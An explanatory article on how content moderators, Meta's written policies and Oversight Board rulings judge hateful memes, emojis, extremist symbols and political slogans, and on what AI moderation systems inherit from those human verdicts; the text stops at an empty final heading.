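# How moderators judge hateful memes, emojis and symbols, and what AI moderation systems inherit from them

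## What makes a picture-and-text post hateful, and who decides

Content moderators check social media posts against a platform's rules and remove the ones that break them. Large platforms usually have a rule against hate speech. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) adopts the United Nations' definition of hate speech as communication that attacks or disparages people "on the basis of who they are". Moderators can apply such a rule fairly easily to a slur. Memes (pictures with a short text), emojis and symbols are harder to judge. Their meaning depends on how the parts fit together and on who posted them, where and when, so two careful people can disagree about the same post.

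Moderators and researchers use the term "multimodal hate" when a post's hateful meaning comes from the combination of image, text, sound or emoji. For example, nobody would object to a photograph of pigeons crowding round a spilled bag of chips, or to the sentence "The Danes are back for the summer". But a post with that sentence printed across the photograph compares Danes to greedy, dirty birds. This insult is mild and invented, but much nastier memes work the same way.

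The pigeon post is more than rude because it picks on a nationality. A protected characteristic is a trait that a policy forbids attacking people for. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, lists these traits in its *Hateful Conduct* policy: race, ethnicity, caste, national origin, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. Age counts only in combination with another listed trait. The same pigeons with the caption "The tourists are back" might annoy tourists, but being a tourist is not a protected characteristic under the policy.

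Changing either the picture or the text can make the post harmless. The sentence about the Danes is a remark about the season when it appears over a photograph of people climbing off a coach, and "The pigeons are back for the summer" is a remark about birds when it appears over the pigeons. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) calls each of these harmless near-copies a benign confounder, defined as "a minimum replacement image or replacement text that flips the label" from hateful to not hateful. The Facebook researchers included such near-copies in a test for AI systems. Software that processes only text gets the same words in the original and the coach version, so it must give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one. Software that processes only pictures fails in the same way on the two pigeon posts. A system has to combine picture and text to judge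 all three posts correctly.

### What a judge may need to know

Even a person who considers the picture and the text together may not know enough to decide. One reason is that the target can be unclear. Meta protects people but allows attacks on concepts and institutions, so it matters whether a post is about Danes or the Danish government. In some languages, that distinction is harder to make. The Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, issues verdicts on posts that bind the company. Its *Myanmar bot* ruling, on a post from April 2021, depended on a Burmese word that can mean either China or Chinese people. Four of Meta's reviewers took the word to mean the people. The Board consulted two translators and concluded that the user had been swearing at the state.

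Whether a post is hateful also depends on who posts it. A Dane who posts the pigeons above a caption about the family holiday is probably joking about himself. Meta's *How review teams work* makes the same point about slurs, which one person may use as hate speech and another as self-empowerment. But a reviewer often cannot tell who is speaking. In *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), the Oversight Board found users who appeared to be Black and to be using monkey emojis about themselves, but it could not verify their identity.

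Whether a picture is hateful also depends on the post it replies to. A pigeon picture means little under a video of children feeding birds, but it adds to the abuse when posted under a Danish family's account of being shouted at in the street. Collecting memes as loose image files loses this context, so *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* includes the surrounding post in its collection.

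Local events can make a post more dangerous, as when the pigeon meme appears the morning after a brawl between residents and Danish visitors. When an attack on an idea or institution might lead to people being harmed, Meta considers whether an election or conflict has raised tension, whether the targeted group has recently suffered violence, and sometimes whether the speaker holds a position of authority.

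The date also matters because symbols pick up new meanings and platforms rewrite their rules. If a Danish football club adopts the pigeon as its mascot in May, a pigeon used as an insult in April may be used to cheer the club by June. An earlier version of Meta's policy listed comparisons of women to household objects as forbidden, but the current version does not.

The last factor is the poster's purpose. A newspaper may reprint the pigeon meme to report on it, a comedian may exaggerate it to ridicule the people who share it, and Danes may adopt it as a symbol of their own. Meta allows people to repeat hateful material to condemn or report on it, and to use slurs about themselves, if their intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the post. It allows hateful material in satire only if the satire ridicules that material.

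All of this depends on intent, which nobody can observe directly. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, a survey of platform policies and detection research, recommends giving the people who label posts more context, such as the conversation thread, the user's history and the norms of the platform. It also acknowledges that labellers with different backgrounds may interpret this context differently, which can reduce agreement, although some disagreements arise because labellers had too little context.

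Some people deliberately make their posts harder to judge. Suppose the pigeon meme catches on and its fans stop writing "Danes". Anyone who knows the meme will read a lone pigeon emoji under a photograph of a Danish family as an insult, while everyone else will think it innocent. That makes the emoji a dog whistle, a term that *Stronger Together* (2025) explains through political messaging, where a speaker uses indirect language to win over one group without provoking another. If the fans switched to the emoji because software kept catching the word, it is also algospeak, a substitute word or emoji that people use to avoid automated moderation. Plenty of algospeak has nothing to do with hate, such as "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex".

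### One post's way through a platform

Suppose someone posts the pigeon meme on Facebook. A classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort content into categories, assesses it first and might predict that it is hate speech. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a separate system then acts on the prediction by deleting the post, demoting it so that fewer people see it, or sending it to a human review team. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes how platforms across the industry remove high-confidence cases immediately and leave the remaining violations, along with appeals, to trained reviewers.

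Meta has reduced its use of automated detection to remove hateful conduct. The company told the Oversight Board that, since its policy announcement of 7 January 2025, it removes such posts in response to reports from users or alerts from outside organisations it calls Trusted Partners. It still acts on automated detection alone in countries in crisis and for some high-risk trends. The pigeon post will therefore probably stay up until someone reports it.

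Reporting a post to Meta does not guarantee that a person will review it. Meta uses software to resolve reports when the software can analyse the post. Software also ranks the remaining reports, and according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, priority goes to posts with the potential for offline harm or viral reach. A report about a joke on Danes with forty views may wait a long time. The two posts with monkey emojis drew dozens of reports between them, but Meta did not prioritise either for human review until users appealed.

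If the pigeon post does come up for review, software assigns it to a queue for someone with the right language and subject knowledge. Large teams, usually of contractors, do this fast first-line work, known as at-scale review. In 2022 Meta counted more than 15,000 reviewers at its partner companies, working in over 50 languages. The reviewer should consider the picture, its text, the caption, the parent post and the comments. The reviewer then decides whether to remove the post and, if so, marks which policy it broke.

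The poster can appeal a removal, and the person who complained can appeal a decision to leave the post up. Another reviewer then looks at the post. At-scale reviewers can also escalate difficult cases to the platform's own policy specialists. A user who loses an appeal may turn to the Oversight Board, which takes only a few of the cases it receives. The Board's selection of a case can change the outcome before it rules. Meta's specialists reversed the reviewers' decisions on both monkey emoji posts because the Board had selected them.

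Human reviewers' part in this process is shrinking. Early in 2026 Meta told the Board that it used large language models for a second opinion, mostly on posts that other systems had already flagged for removal. In March Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside vendors and deploy newer AI systems over the next few years, with people keeping "the most complex, high‑impact decisions". By the middle of the year such models had taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. Employees have since complained that the models handle nuance poorly, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), while Meta maintains that the models make fewer mistakes than people do.

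A model of this kind needs both the photograph and the words to judge the pigeon meme. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. It works as a policy-reading model when an operator gives it the written policy with each post and asks it to apply the rules.

### Where the verdict goes next

Meta keeps the reviewer's decision on the pigeons after the case closes. The Oversight Board's *Data Policy* says the decision enters the case history, which Meta passes to the Board if the user appeals that far. The decision can also become training data. Meta says reviewers who make a decision are "simultaneously training and refining our technology", and the policy they mark serves as the label. In an April 2026 update to its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), Meta added that it generally refreshes the training data for its hateful conduct classifiers daily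 with content from user reports.

A label made for training can also lead to the removal of a live post, as happened in the Burmese case. No user had reported the post. Facebook's system selected a reshare of it for classifier training, a reviewer labelled the reshare as hate speech, and Facebook deleted it. An internal bot then found the original, two more reviewers judged it to be hate speech, and a fourth rejected the appeal.

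Meta can also add an image that reviewers have judged to a matching bank. It converts the image into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and software then compares other images with the bank and can delete every match. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how a reviewer wrongly banked a cartoon about police violence as material from a criminal organisation, even though two reviewers are supposed to agree before an image enters that type of bank. Software removed one user's copy 16 months after the user posted it. Of the 215 people who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 210 won, but the entry stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

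Such an entry is a static safety tag, a fixed label that ties a post, symbol or category to a verdict and carries no date or context. A list that marks the pigeon emoji as anti-Danish would contain another. Neither the bank nor such a list could record context such as the cartoon's purpose as a protest or the pigeon's link to the football club.

According to heise online, Meta trained its newer models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Meta says that samples of the posts these models act on will go into the classifiers' training data. An appeal reviewer's misreading of the pigeons could therefore reach a classifier through the newer models.

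Usually, very little information passes along these routes. Kiela and colleagues chose a definition of hate speech that yields an "actionable" label, under which a platform removes hateful posts and leaves up everything else, however distasteful. Platforms need such a label because they have to decide what to do with each post. But the reviewer may have considered the brawl, the mascot and the Danish holidaymaker, and a yes-or-no label records none of them.

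### Scoring a model against people

Researchers and platforms test a model by comparing its output with reference labels, the verdicts they treat as correct. For example, moderators might mark 50 of 1,000 posts with pigeons in them as violations. A model might flag 40 posts, including 30 of the moderators' 50.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of violations that the model flagged, 30 out of 50, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two into one number, which sits closer to the lower of them:

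F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Accuracy alone would make the model look better than it is. The model agrees with the moderators on 970 of the 1,000 posts, or 97%, but one that never flagged anything would agree on 95%.

The ten harmless posts that the model flagged would be overenforcement if the platform removed them, and the 20 violations it missed are underenforcement. A platform can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Meta told the Oversight Board that its classifiers prioritise explicit violations to limit wrongful removals, which favours precision and probably lowers recall on coded material. Meta has also said that it continuously monitors the classifiers' precision, but precision does not count missed posts, such as the two monkey emoji posts.

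These scores also depend on whether the moderators were right. Suppose policy specialists review the ten supposedly harmless posts and find that all of them were attacks. The model's precision would rise to 100%, its recall to 40 out of 60 and its F1 to 0.80, even though the model hadn't changed. Calabrese and colleagues note that platforms treat their professional moderators' decisions as the ground truth. This raises the questions of how people settle these cases and what a model inherits from them when it is trained or scored on their decisions.

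## What the written rules tell moderators to do

A reviewer who opens the pigeon meme has to apply Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which amounts to four questions. Does the post target people? Does it target them because of a protected characteristic? Does it attack them in one of the ways that Meta lists? Does an exception apply? The post violates the policy only if the first three answers are yes and the last is no.

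A meme that puts the caption "The Danes" over a photograph of pigeons targets people, because it is about Danes. Meta's rules against the most serious attacks do not protect a group that a post describes as having committed violent or sexual crimes, or one that makes up less than half of a larger group. The caption "The Danes who started the brawl" therefore gets more leeway than "The Danes". Moderators cannot tell from the photograph alone whether the poster means all Danes or a few of them.

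Nationality is a protected characteristic, so the answer to the second question is also yes. Meta protects refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers only from the most serious attacks. It gives some protection to traits such as occupation when a post mentions them alongside a protected characteristic, as in "Danish dentists". It also treats certain words as proxies for a protected characteristic where local usage supports that. If everyone in a resort calls the Danes "the coach party", a reviewer may have to read the phrase as a reference to nationality. The public policy does not list these proxies.

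Meta sorts attacks into two tiers and forbids both, in words and in pictures. Tier 1 holds the most serious:

- comparisons with insects, microbes, monsters or animals "culturally perceived as inferior"
- allegations of violent or sexual crime
- hopes that people will die or fall ill
- slurs
- mockery of hate crimes and their victims
- stereotypes with a history of intimidation or violence behind them, such as Blackface and Holocaust denial

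Tier 2 covers insults about character, intelligence or dirtiness, calls to exclude people, some cursing, and statements that a group makes the speaker sick.

Meta's examples of animal comparisons pair Black people with apes, Jewish people with rats, Muslim people with pigs and Mexican people with worms. Pigeons are not on the list, but it is open-ended, so the reviewer must decide whether people look down on pigeons. A reviewer who thinks they don't could still treat the meme as a Tier 2 insult about dirtiness. For Danes the choice hardly matters, because the post is removed either way. If the caption read "The refugees are back for the summer", the choice would determine whether the post is removed, because Tier 2 does not cover refugees.

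The last question is whether the poster is condemning the meme, reporting on it, using it about themselves or satirising it. Meta lists satire among the rules that need "additional information and/or context to enforce", which suggests that an at-scale reviewer would have to escalate a claim of satire. Meta's list of attacks also includes other exceptions. For example, it forbids calls to shut a group out of the labour market but allows arguments for limiting military, police and teaching jobs by gender.

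### What changed in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta changed its policy's subject from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct", rewrote much of the text and shortened the list of attacks. It deleted most of the rules against plain statements of hatred or contempt, and the current list keeps only expressions such as "make me vomit". A photograph of a tour group captioned "I can't stand Danes" used to violate the policy, as did "I hate Danes" and "Danes are disgusting". Meta also stopped listing denials that a group exists, the use of "it" for transgender or non-binary people, and general claims that one group is better than another, although it still forbids unsupported claims about inherent intelligence.

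Comparisons with filth and allegations of ordinary crimes such as theft have moved from Tier 1 to Tier 2, where they now appear as insults about "dirtiness" and "basic criminality". This affects immigrants in particular, because Tier 2 does not cover immigration status. On its face, the current text allows a meme that calls immigrants thieves.

Meta also now allows people to allege that others are mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, which it justifies by citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". It cut the introduction's sentence about hate speech creating "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and sometimes promoting violence offline.

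Kate Klonick, a legal scholar at St. John's University, told The Intercept (2025) that the changes amounted to "the open political capture of Facebook". She did not think the old rules had been neutral either, since drawing such lines "was always a political enterprise". The Oversight Board asked Meta to study how the changes might harm LGBTQIA+ people and to drop the word "transgenderism". Meta replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand and accounted for other safeguards, such as its remaining policies and user reports. At the end of 2025, it was still considering both requests.

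The word was still in the policy in late November 2026, and Meta had logged no further revision. That is a long pause compared with earlier years. Meta's change log for the old hate speech policy has 25 dated entries between May 2018 and February 2024.

### Emojis and implied meanings

Meta can remove posts with "ambiguous or implicit language" if the context makes the violation reasonably clear, so even a lone pigeon emoji, which contains no insult and names nobody, can be removed in some contexts. Meta told the Oversight Board that it considers no emoji a violation in itself, because meanings vary between users and regions. The Board's search of popular posts supports this for the monkey emoji, which mostly accompanied videos of monkeys, memes and pranks.

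Meta gives reviewers an internal list of common emojis and what they might mean. It includes the monkey and the banana as possible comparisons between people and animals. Listing the banana helps reviewers who have never come across the insult and might see only a piece of fruit. But the list is illustrative, so reviewers should not treat it as a set of static safety tags, removing a post merely because it contains a banana or clearing one because its emoji is not listed.

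As with any meme, reviewers are supposed to work out the meaning from the rest of the post and the surrounding thread. Meta adds that visual signals can identify the target as well as the comparison. For example, if someone posts a pigeon emoji under a photograph of a family with a Danish flag on their beach towel, the flag could identify Danes as the target and the emoji could insult them by comparing them to pigeons, without any text.

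This is sensible advice, but it leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment. Neither the Board's ruling nor Meta's response to it specifies how much evidence is enough, so a flag on a towel might satisfy one reviewer and not another.

### Symbols of banned groups

Meta is stricter with the symbols of groups it has banned. Its *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy covers terrorist, criminal and hate organisations, as well as four ideologies: Nazism, white supremacy, white nationalism and white separatism. A designated symbol is one Meta has listed as tied to such a group or ideology. If a post uses one to glorify, support or represent the group or ideology, Meta removes the post and gives the account a strike (a recorded penalty).

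Many posts are less clear than that, and their treatment depends on the symbol. Meta sorts designated symbols into three groups, which the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) details.

| Group | Criterion for membership | Treatment at scale | Posted without caption or context | Strike for a captionless post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notorious symbols (very short list) | Publicly known as aliases of a banned group, which uses them "routinely and heavily" | Violating in themselves | Meta removes the post | Yes, if the symbol is the main focus of the image; otherwise no |
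| Mostly hateful symbols (much longer list), such as the Kolovrat | Appear mostly in the context of a banned group or ideology | Violating, unless the context is allowed, such as political discussion | Meta removes the post, whether or not the symbol is the main focus | No |
| Often innocent symbols (very short list), such as the Odal rune | Linked to a banned group but also common in harmless contexts | Allowed, unless specialists find on escalation that the context is hateful | Meta removes the post | No |

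The Kolovrat is a type of swastika that neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans use. The Nazis appropriated the Odal rune, a letter of an old European alphabet.

The table's entry for the Odal rune is puzzling. At-scale reviewers are supposed to leave the rune alone, yet Meta says it removes the rune when someone posts it without a caption. The two rules are compatible if Meta removes the rune only after a specialist sees the post, but the ruling does not explain how a rune without a caption would reach a specialist.

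The group Meta assigns a symbol to determines much of a case before any reviewer sees the post, so it matters whether the group is right. By June 2025 the company had not completed a systematic audit of the notorious symbols or the often innocent ones. It said it continuously updated the long list of mostly hateful symbols. The Board noted that the use of symbols changes over time and said the lists should cover hateful ideologies across the world. It asked Meta to adopt an evidence-based process for adding symbols, audit all the lists periodically and publish an explanation of how they work.

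Meta's cautious August 2025 response, *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations*, commits the company to "assess the feasibility" of a clearer process for adding and removing symbols, and to consider evaluating the existing ones as part of it. Meta also said it would consider how much to publish.

The Oversight Board also worried about overenforcement and wanted an alarm for sudden waves of wrongful removals. Meta replied that it already had one for its matching banks, which flags an entry when it starts to match many harmless posts. That should help when many people share copies of one image, but it probably would not reveal that reviewers were wrongly removing hundreds of different photographs of the same rune. According to the Board, Meta does not collect detailed enough data on how it enforces these rules.

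Outsiders can't check Meta's full list of the most dangerous groups and people either. Meta has refused to publish it, arguing that this would help those listed evade enforcement and could endanger employees. Users can consult the US government lists of terrorist organisations that Meta draws on, but Meta's list of hate groups has no public equivalent. An artist who wants to sell prints of a rune therefore has to guess how Meta classes it.

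### Intent and the treatment of ambiguity

The *Hateful Conduct* policy defines most attacks by what a post contains, so a reviewer can recognise a comparison between Danes and rats without knowing the poster's intent. Intent matters mainly in the exceptions, which allow the same comparison if the poster clearly means to condemn it.

Other platforms' rules have treated intent differently. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* quotes several policies as they stood in May 2024. TikTok's definition of hate speech covered content that "intends to or does attack" people over a protected attribute. Either the purpose or the effect was enough, so a moderator could remove a coded insult even if the poster's purpose remained doubtful. Twitter, now X, defined hateful entities as those that had "systematically and intentionally" promoted hateful conduct, so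 a moderator had to judge a group's intent before calling it hateful.

The survey compares content moderation, where reviewers must infer intent, with contract law, which treats a signature as an objective sign that someone means to be bound. Social media posts seldom contain such a clear sign of intent, and people who use dog whistles deliberately avoid giving one.

The survey suggests that platforms could ask people about their purpose before they post certain kinds of content. Reviewers could use the answer when judging the post, and being asked might make the poster reconsider. A determined racist could lie. The survey also notes that such prompts conflict with business models that depend on people posting without interruption. It leaves open whether intent is the right test, since some approaches to moderation look at observable harm instead.

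When a reviewer cannot tell what a poster meant, the outcome depends on which of Meta's policies applies. Under *Hateful Conduct*, Meta "may remove" hateful material that someone might be repeating to condemn it. The policy on banned groups and ideologies is stricter: "we default to removing content." Suppose someone finds a badge with a mostly hateful symbol in a grandfather's attic and posts a photograph of it without a caption. Reviewers should remove the post. If the caption is "Does anyone know which unit this belonged to?", they should leave it up, because Meta counts questions that express no approval as neutral discussion.

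Meta requires posters to make their intent clear because it considers these ideologies "inherently tied to violence" and wants to leave room for discussion while limiting the risk of harm offline. Without this requirement, supporters of a banned group could safely post its emblem as long as they added no comment. The Oversight Board observed that people can use hate symbols as rallying points to recruit others while evading moderation.

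This approach harms people who use a symbol innocently and don't think to explain it. In the Kolovrat case, a minority of the Board warned that relying on "unclear references" could lead to unnecessary removals, and suggested that Meta could recommend such posts less instead of deleting them. The ruling also cites the UN Human Rights Committee, which advises states to restrict symbols only in exceptional cases, where they are "directly and predominantly associated with incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". Meta is not a state, but it is hard to see how a symbol that Meta itself classifies as often innocent could meet that standard without a caption.

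The public policy also understates how much falls under the default. It says unclear references include unclear humour and captionless or positive references. The internal definition of a reference, which Meta disclosed to the Board, adds "incidental depictions" and symbols. Someone photographed in front of a wall with a banned emblem on it could read the public rule carefully and not expect the photo to be removed. Meta agreed in August 2025 to describe its approach to references more clearly, but the public policy still did not include the internal definition in October 2026.

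Meta used to presume that "shaheed", an ambiguous Arabic word often translated as "martyr", broke its rules whenever it referred to a banned person. The Board recommended looking for signals of violence instead: a picture of a weapon, a statement about carrying or using one, or a mention of a designated attack. By the end of 2025, Meta had added these signals to its internal guidance but had not yet updated the public text. Reviewers can check for a weapon far more reliably than they can judge a poster's state of mind, but people who know the signals can avoid them.

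### Training and audits

Meta needs all its reviewers to answer these questions the same way. The company told the Oversight Board that it regularly retrains them on the policies and audits every review team weekly to find where they make mistakes. It also holds bi-weekly sessions where reviewers can ask about details of the rules.

These measures probably work better for some mistakes than for others. An auditor can easily tell that a reviewer ignored a caption. It is harder to tell that a reviewer was wrong about whether people look down on pigeons, because the auditor has to make the same judgement. The sessions may help more with judgements like this if they let reviewers agree on an answer before a similar case comes up. The Board's ruling doesn't include audit results, so it doesn't show how often reviewers depart from the guidance.

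Moderators can depart from the written rules. In the monkey emoji cases, reviewers had the list of emojis, the instruction to consider the whole context, and a public rule that explicitly covers comparisons between Black people and apes. They still left both posts up on appeal. Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews, misapplied guidance on emojis, and problems with language and software. One of these problems sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. The specialists who overruled the reviewers applied the same written rule.

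## How published rulings judged emojis, runes and slogans

When at-scale reviewers remove a post, they mark which policy it broke. The Oversight Board writes thousands of words on why a post should stay up or come down, and includes the views of members who disagreed. Outsiders can therefore follow its reasoning about an emoji or a rune step by step.

### What the Board can do, and which cases it takes

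Users can ask the Oversight Board to restore a post that Meta removed or to remove one that Meta left up, and Meta can refer cases itself. A five-member panel decides each case, and a majority of the full Board must approve the decision. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes full rulings with recommendations, short rulings for cases in which Meta reverses its decision after the Board selects the case, and fast rulings for emergencies. Meta must carry out all three kinds of ruling.

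A ruling binds Meta only on the posts in the case. After the emoji ruling, Meta also promised to act on copies of one of the posts, but only if the content was identical, the context was the same, and action was technically and operationally possible. A slightly different video would need a new judgement. The Board's recommendations can reach further because they concern Meta's rules and systems, but Meta can reject them. It only has to respond within 60 days, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026).

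The Oversight Board's cases are a poor sample of everyday moderation. The Board gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. Meta referred three posts with far-right symbols to the Board because it found them "significant and difficult". Users who bring a case must be persistent enough to appeal first to Meta and then to the Board. The Board overturned Meta's original decisions on both monkey emoji posts. Its rulings help explain how such mistakes happen, but they don't show how often reviewers make them.

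### Two posts with monkey emojis

Both posts date from May 2025. In one, a Facebook user in Brazil posted a scene from the film *The Hangover*, dubbed in Portuguese, in which two men each claim to own a monkey. Text on the video labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and referred to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji.

In Ireland, an Instagram user posted a video about seeing teenagers shout a racist slur at a Black woman in the street. Someone commented that they wanted the situation to "blow up" and looked forward to "some glorious fun" in the street. The comment used monkey emojis in place of a word for the people the commenter expected to meet there.

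Meta's automated systems flagged both posts as possible hateful conduct but took no action on either. According to the Oversight Board, the classifier classified the Brazilian post as harmless. It did not act on the Irish comment because it could not confidently identify the language as English. Neither review used a large language model.

Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment, but neither got priority for human review. A routing fault sent the Brazilian post for "initial assessment" by a reviewer who did not know Portuguese, but it is unclear whether this happened before the appeal. Human reviewers considered both on appeal and left them up.

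When Meta's specialists reconsidered the cases, they interpreted the Brazilian video as being about how European clubs compete for Brazilian players, who are often Black. Rival fans had recently compared some of these players to monkeys, and the specialists concluded that the emoji made the same comparison. The Irish comment appeared under a video about the harassment of a Black woman. The specialists concluded that its emojis referred to Black people and that it expressed a wish to do what the teenagers had done. Meta removed both posts in July 2025.

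Meta gave several causes for the reviewers' mistakes, including ambiguous context and misapplied guidance, but the ruling links only the routing fault to a specific post. The Oversight Board called the violations clear, so it evidently did not accept ambiguity as an excuse.

For the Irish comment, that seems right. The comment and the video above it contained everything a reviewer needed, so a reviewer who missed the point had probably not looked at the video or had not applied the guidance. The Brazilian post is harder because the reviewer had to understand Portuguese, know that the two clubs recruit young Brazilians, and know about the abuse of Black players. Anyone who lacked one of these might have seen only a joke about transfers. Meta says it has fixed the routing fault and coached the reviewers. Coaching can teach reviewers to open the parent video, but it is less likely to teach them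 the football background that the Brazilian post required.

The Board also searched for the emoji in popular public posts. Among the 150 with the most engagement, its use was mostly harmless outside football, but many of the football posts used it to dehumanise players, and fewer discussed or condemned the racism. A reviewer therefore has more reason to be suspicious when the emoji appears under a photograph of a Black striker than under a video from a zoo. The search is only a rough guide, because the most popular posts may not resemble a comment like the Irish one.

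The Board considered whether Meta could have left the posts up with a warning screen or shown them to fewer people, and decided that neither would adequately protect Black users. For more ambiguous posts, it encouraged milder measures, such as giving users a chance to reconsider and delete what they wrote.

### One rune, two verdicts

Two of the three symbol posts contained the Odal rune, which Meta lists among its often innocent symbols. One was a set of selfies of a woman, posted on Instagram in October 2024 with the rune in the caption. Meta's specialists removed it, and in June 2025 the Oversight Board agreed that it glorified white supremacy. The Board relied on several cues:

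- The woman wore an iron cross with a swastika on it. The iron cross is a German military medal that the Nazis altered and neo-Nazis later adopted.
- Her T-shirt and the caption contained the slogan "Defend Europe", which white supremacists and anti-migrant groups use.
- The slogan on the T-shirt was in Fraktur, a typeface that people sometimes associate with Nazis.
- In the caption, the rune appeared with symbols that formed a rifle, a flexed bicep and hearts.

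The Board thought that each cue might not break the rules alone, but that together they amounted to explicit glorification. Someone might use Fraktur because they like old newspapers, but it is much harder to think of an innocent reason for combining it with the slogan, the medal and the rifle.

The other post, from February 2024, contained drawings of the rune wrapped round a sword, with a quotation about blood and fate from Ernst Jünger, a German nationalist writer and soldier who criticised the Nazi party. The caption gave an early history of the rune, called it a symbol of "heritage, homeland, and family" and offered prints for sale. Meta left the post up and the Board agreed. The Board found the description "seemingly neutral" and thought the sword could suggest violence, but did not consider a single indicator enough to justify removing the post.

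That count is open to argument, because someone has to decide which details are indicators. The caption's history of the rune left out the Nazis' use of it. A suspicious reader could add this omission to the sword, the blood, the nationalist author and the homeland, and arrive at five indicators. Meta acknowledged that the quotation was harder to assess than the rest of the post.

The two verdicts also cannot show which cue made the difference, because these posts, unlike a hateful meme and its benign confounder, differ in almost everything except the rune.

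Board members disagreed about the remaining symbol post. An Instagram user posted it in April 2016, and it had fewer than 100 views. It showed a woman with the lower half of her face covered by a scarf bearing the words "Slavic Army" and a Kolovrat, the swastika-like symbol that Meta classes as mostly hateful. In the caption, the user expressed pride in being Slavic and said the Kolovrat stood for love, peace and faith as well as hate and war. The user also hoped for an awakening of their people and spoke of pursuing dreams "to the death".

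Meta removed the post for referencing a hateful ideology. A majority of the Board went further and found that it glorified white nationalism. The majority concluded from the post's references to pride, an army, an awakening and a willingness to die together that the user meant to justify violence. Only the more serious finding, glorification, adds a strike to the user's account.

A minority thought the post was neither. They objected to automatically linking Slavic pride with white nationalism, because Slavic pride also has cultural and historical meanings. They thought the post might qualify as social and political discussion, which Meta allows. They also saw no direct risk of imminent violence, while the majority thought followers might take the post as a call to act. None of the three users behind the symbol posts sent the Board a statement, so the Board had no explanation from this user.

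### A slogan with several meanings

In the Oversight Board's *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024), members agreed about every post but disagreed about the rule. The slogan refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, which covers Israel and the Palestinian territories it occupies. Palestinian protesters have used it since the late 1940s. Hamas, which Meta bans, adopted it in its 2017 charter. Some people understand it as a call to destroy Israel and drive out its Jewish population, and others as a call for equal rights, self-determination or an end to the war in Gaza.

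The Board considered three Facebook posts from November 2023, the month after Hamas attacked Israel. One was a comment with the slogan as a hashtag, alongside "#DefundIsrael" and hearts in the colours of the Palestinian flag. Another was an image of watermelon slices that spelled out the slogan. The image had about 8 million views, and 937 users reported it. The third was a Canadian community organisation's statement of solidarity with Palestinians of several faiths. All the members agreed the posts should stay up, because they expressed support for Palestinians without calling for violence or praising Hamas.

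The members split over what Meta should do when a post provides less context. The majority held that the slogan has too many meanings to count against a post by itself. They rejected banning it, removing it by default, and even using it as a signal to send a post for review. A minority thought the October attack had changed the slogan's meaning. They wanted Meta to presume that it glorifies Hamas unless the post clearly shows otherwise, and to give moderators a list of signals that a post should stay up.

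If a user posts the slogan with no picture, caption or hashtag, the majority would leave it up and the minority would remove it. Meta already applies something like the minority's approach to a Kolovrat without a caption. The majority objected to extending that approach to the slogan because many innocent people would lose political speech during a war. The minority thought the risk of violence outweighed this loss, and that people who wanted to show solidarity could make their meaning clear.

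The majority accepted that Meta could remove a post with the slogan if other parts of it called for violence or exclusion. Members of the public suggested examples, such as the words "go back to Poland" or a picture of a paraglider, which recalls the attackers. The Board also considered the speaker, the intent, the form and reach of the post and the likelihood of harm. These factors come from the Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations framework for deciding when hateful speech amounts to incitement. The Board did not count the watermelon image's 8 million views against it because it saw no clear risk of harm.

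Data on how people use the slogan gives the majority's view some support. Researchers working for the Board counted about 1,400 uses in English on Facebook in the six months before the attack and 82,082 in the almost six months after it. They found posts about the war's victims, a ceasefire and Palestinian rights, but none that explicitly called for the death of Jewish people or supported the attack. However, their tool did not include posts that Meta had already removed, where such material would probably have been. Meta separately checked posts that used the slogan as a hashtag and found a handful of violations, all for reasons other than the slogan.

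Public authorities have also disagreed about the slogan. A German court in Münster held that the slogan on its own could not be interpreted as incitement because it has several meanings. The US House of Representatives voted 377 to 44 for a resolution condemning it as antisemitic.

### A faked video of a politician

The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), a September ruling, depended on whom a post was attacking. A Facebook user posted a video, apparently AI-generated, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to welcome refugees "even if they rape our women". Meta argued, in a document of the same title (2026), that the claim concerned some refugees rather than all or most of them, and that the video seemed intended as comedy. A majority of the Board decided that the video accused refugees as a whole of sexual crime, one of the serious attacks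 from which Meta protects them. A minority thought it was aimed at the councillor's supposed views, and wanted a higher threshold for removing political speech. No human reviewer had looked at the video before the case reached the Board, though the councillor herself had reported it. In an earlier ruling, the Board had asked Meta for clear criteria on when a picture counts as an allegation of serious crime by a protected group. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counted nine further recommendations across this ruling and another issued the same day, about a faked video of a young Muslim campaigner.

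### What the Board asked Meta to change

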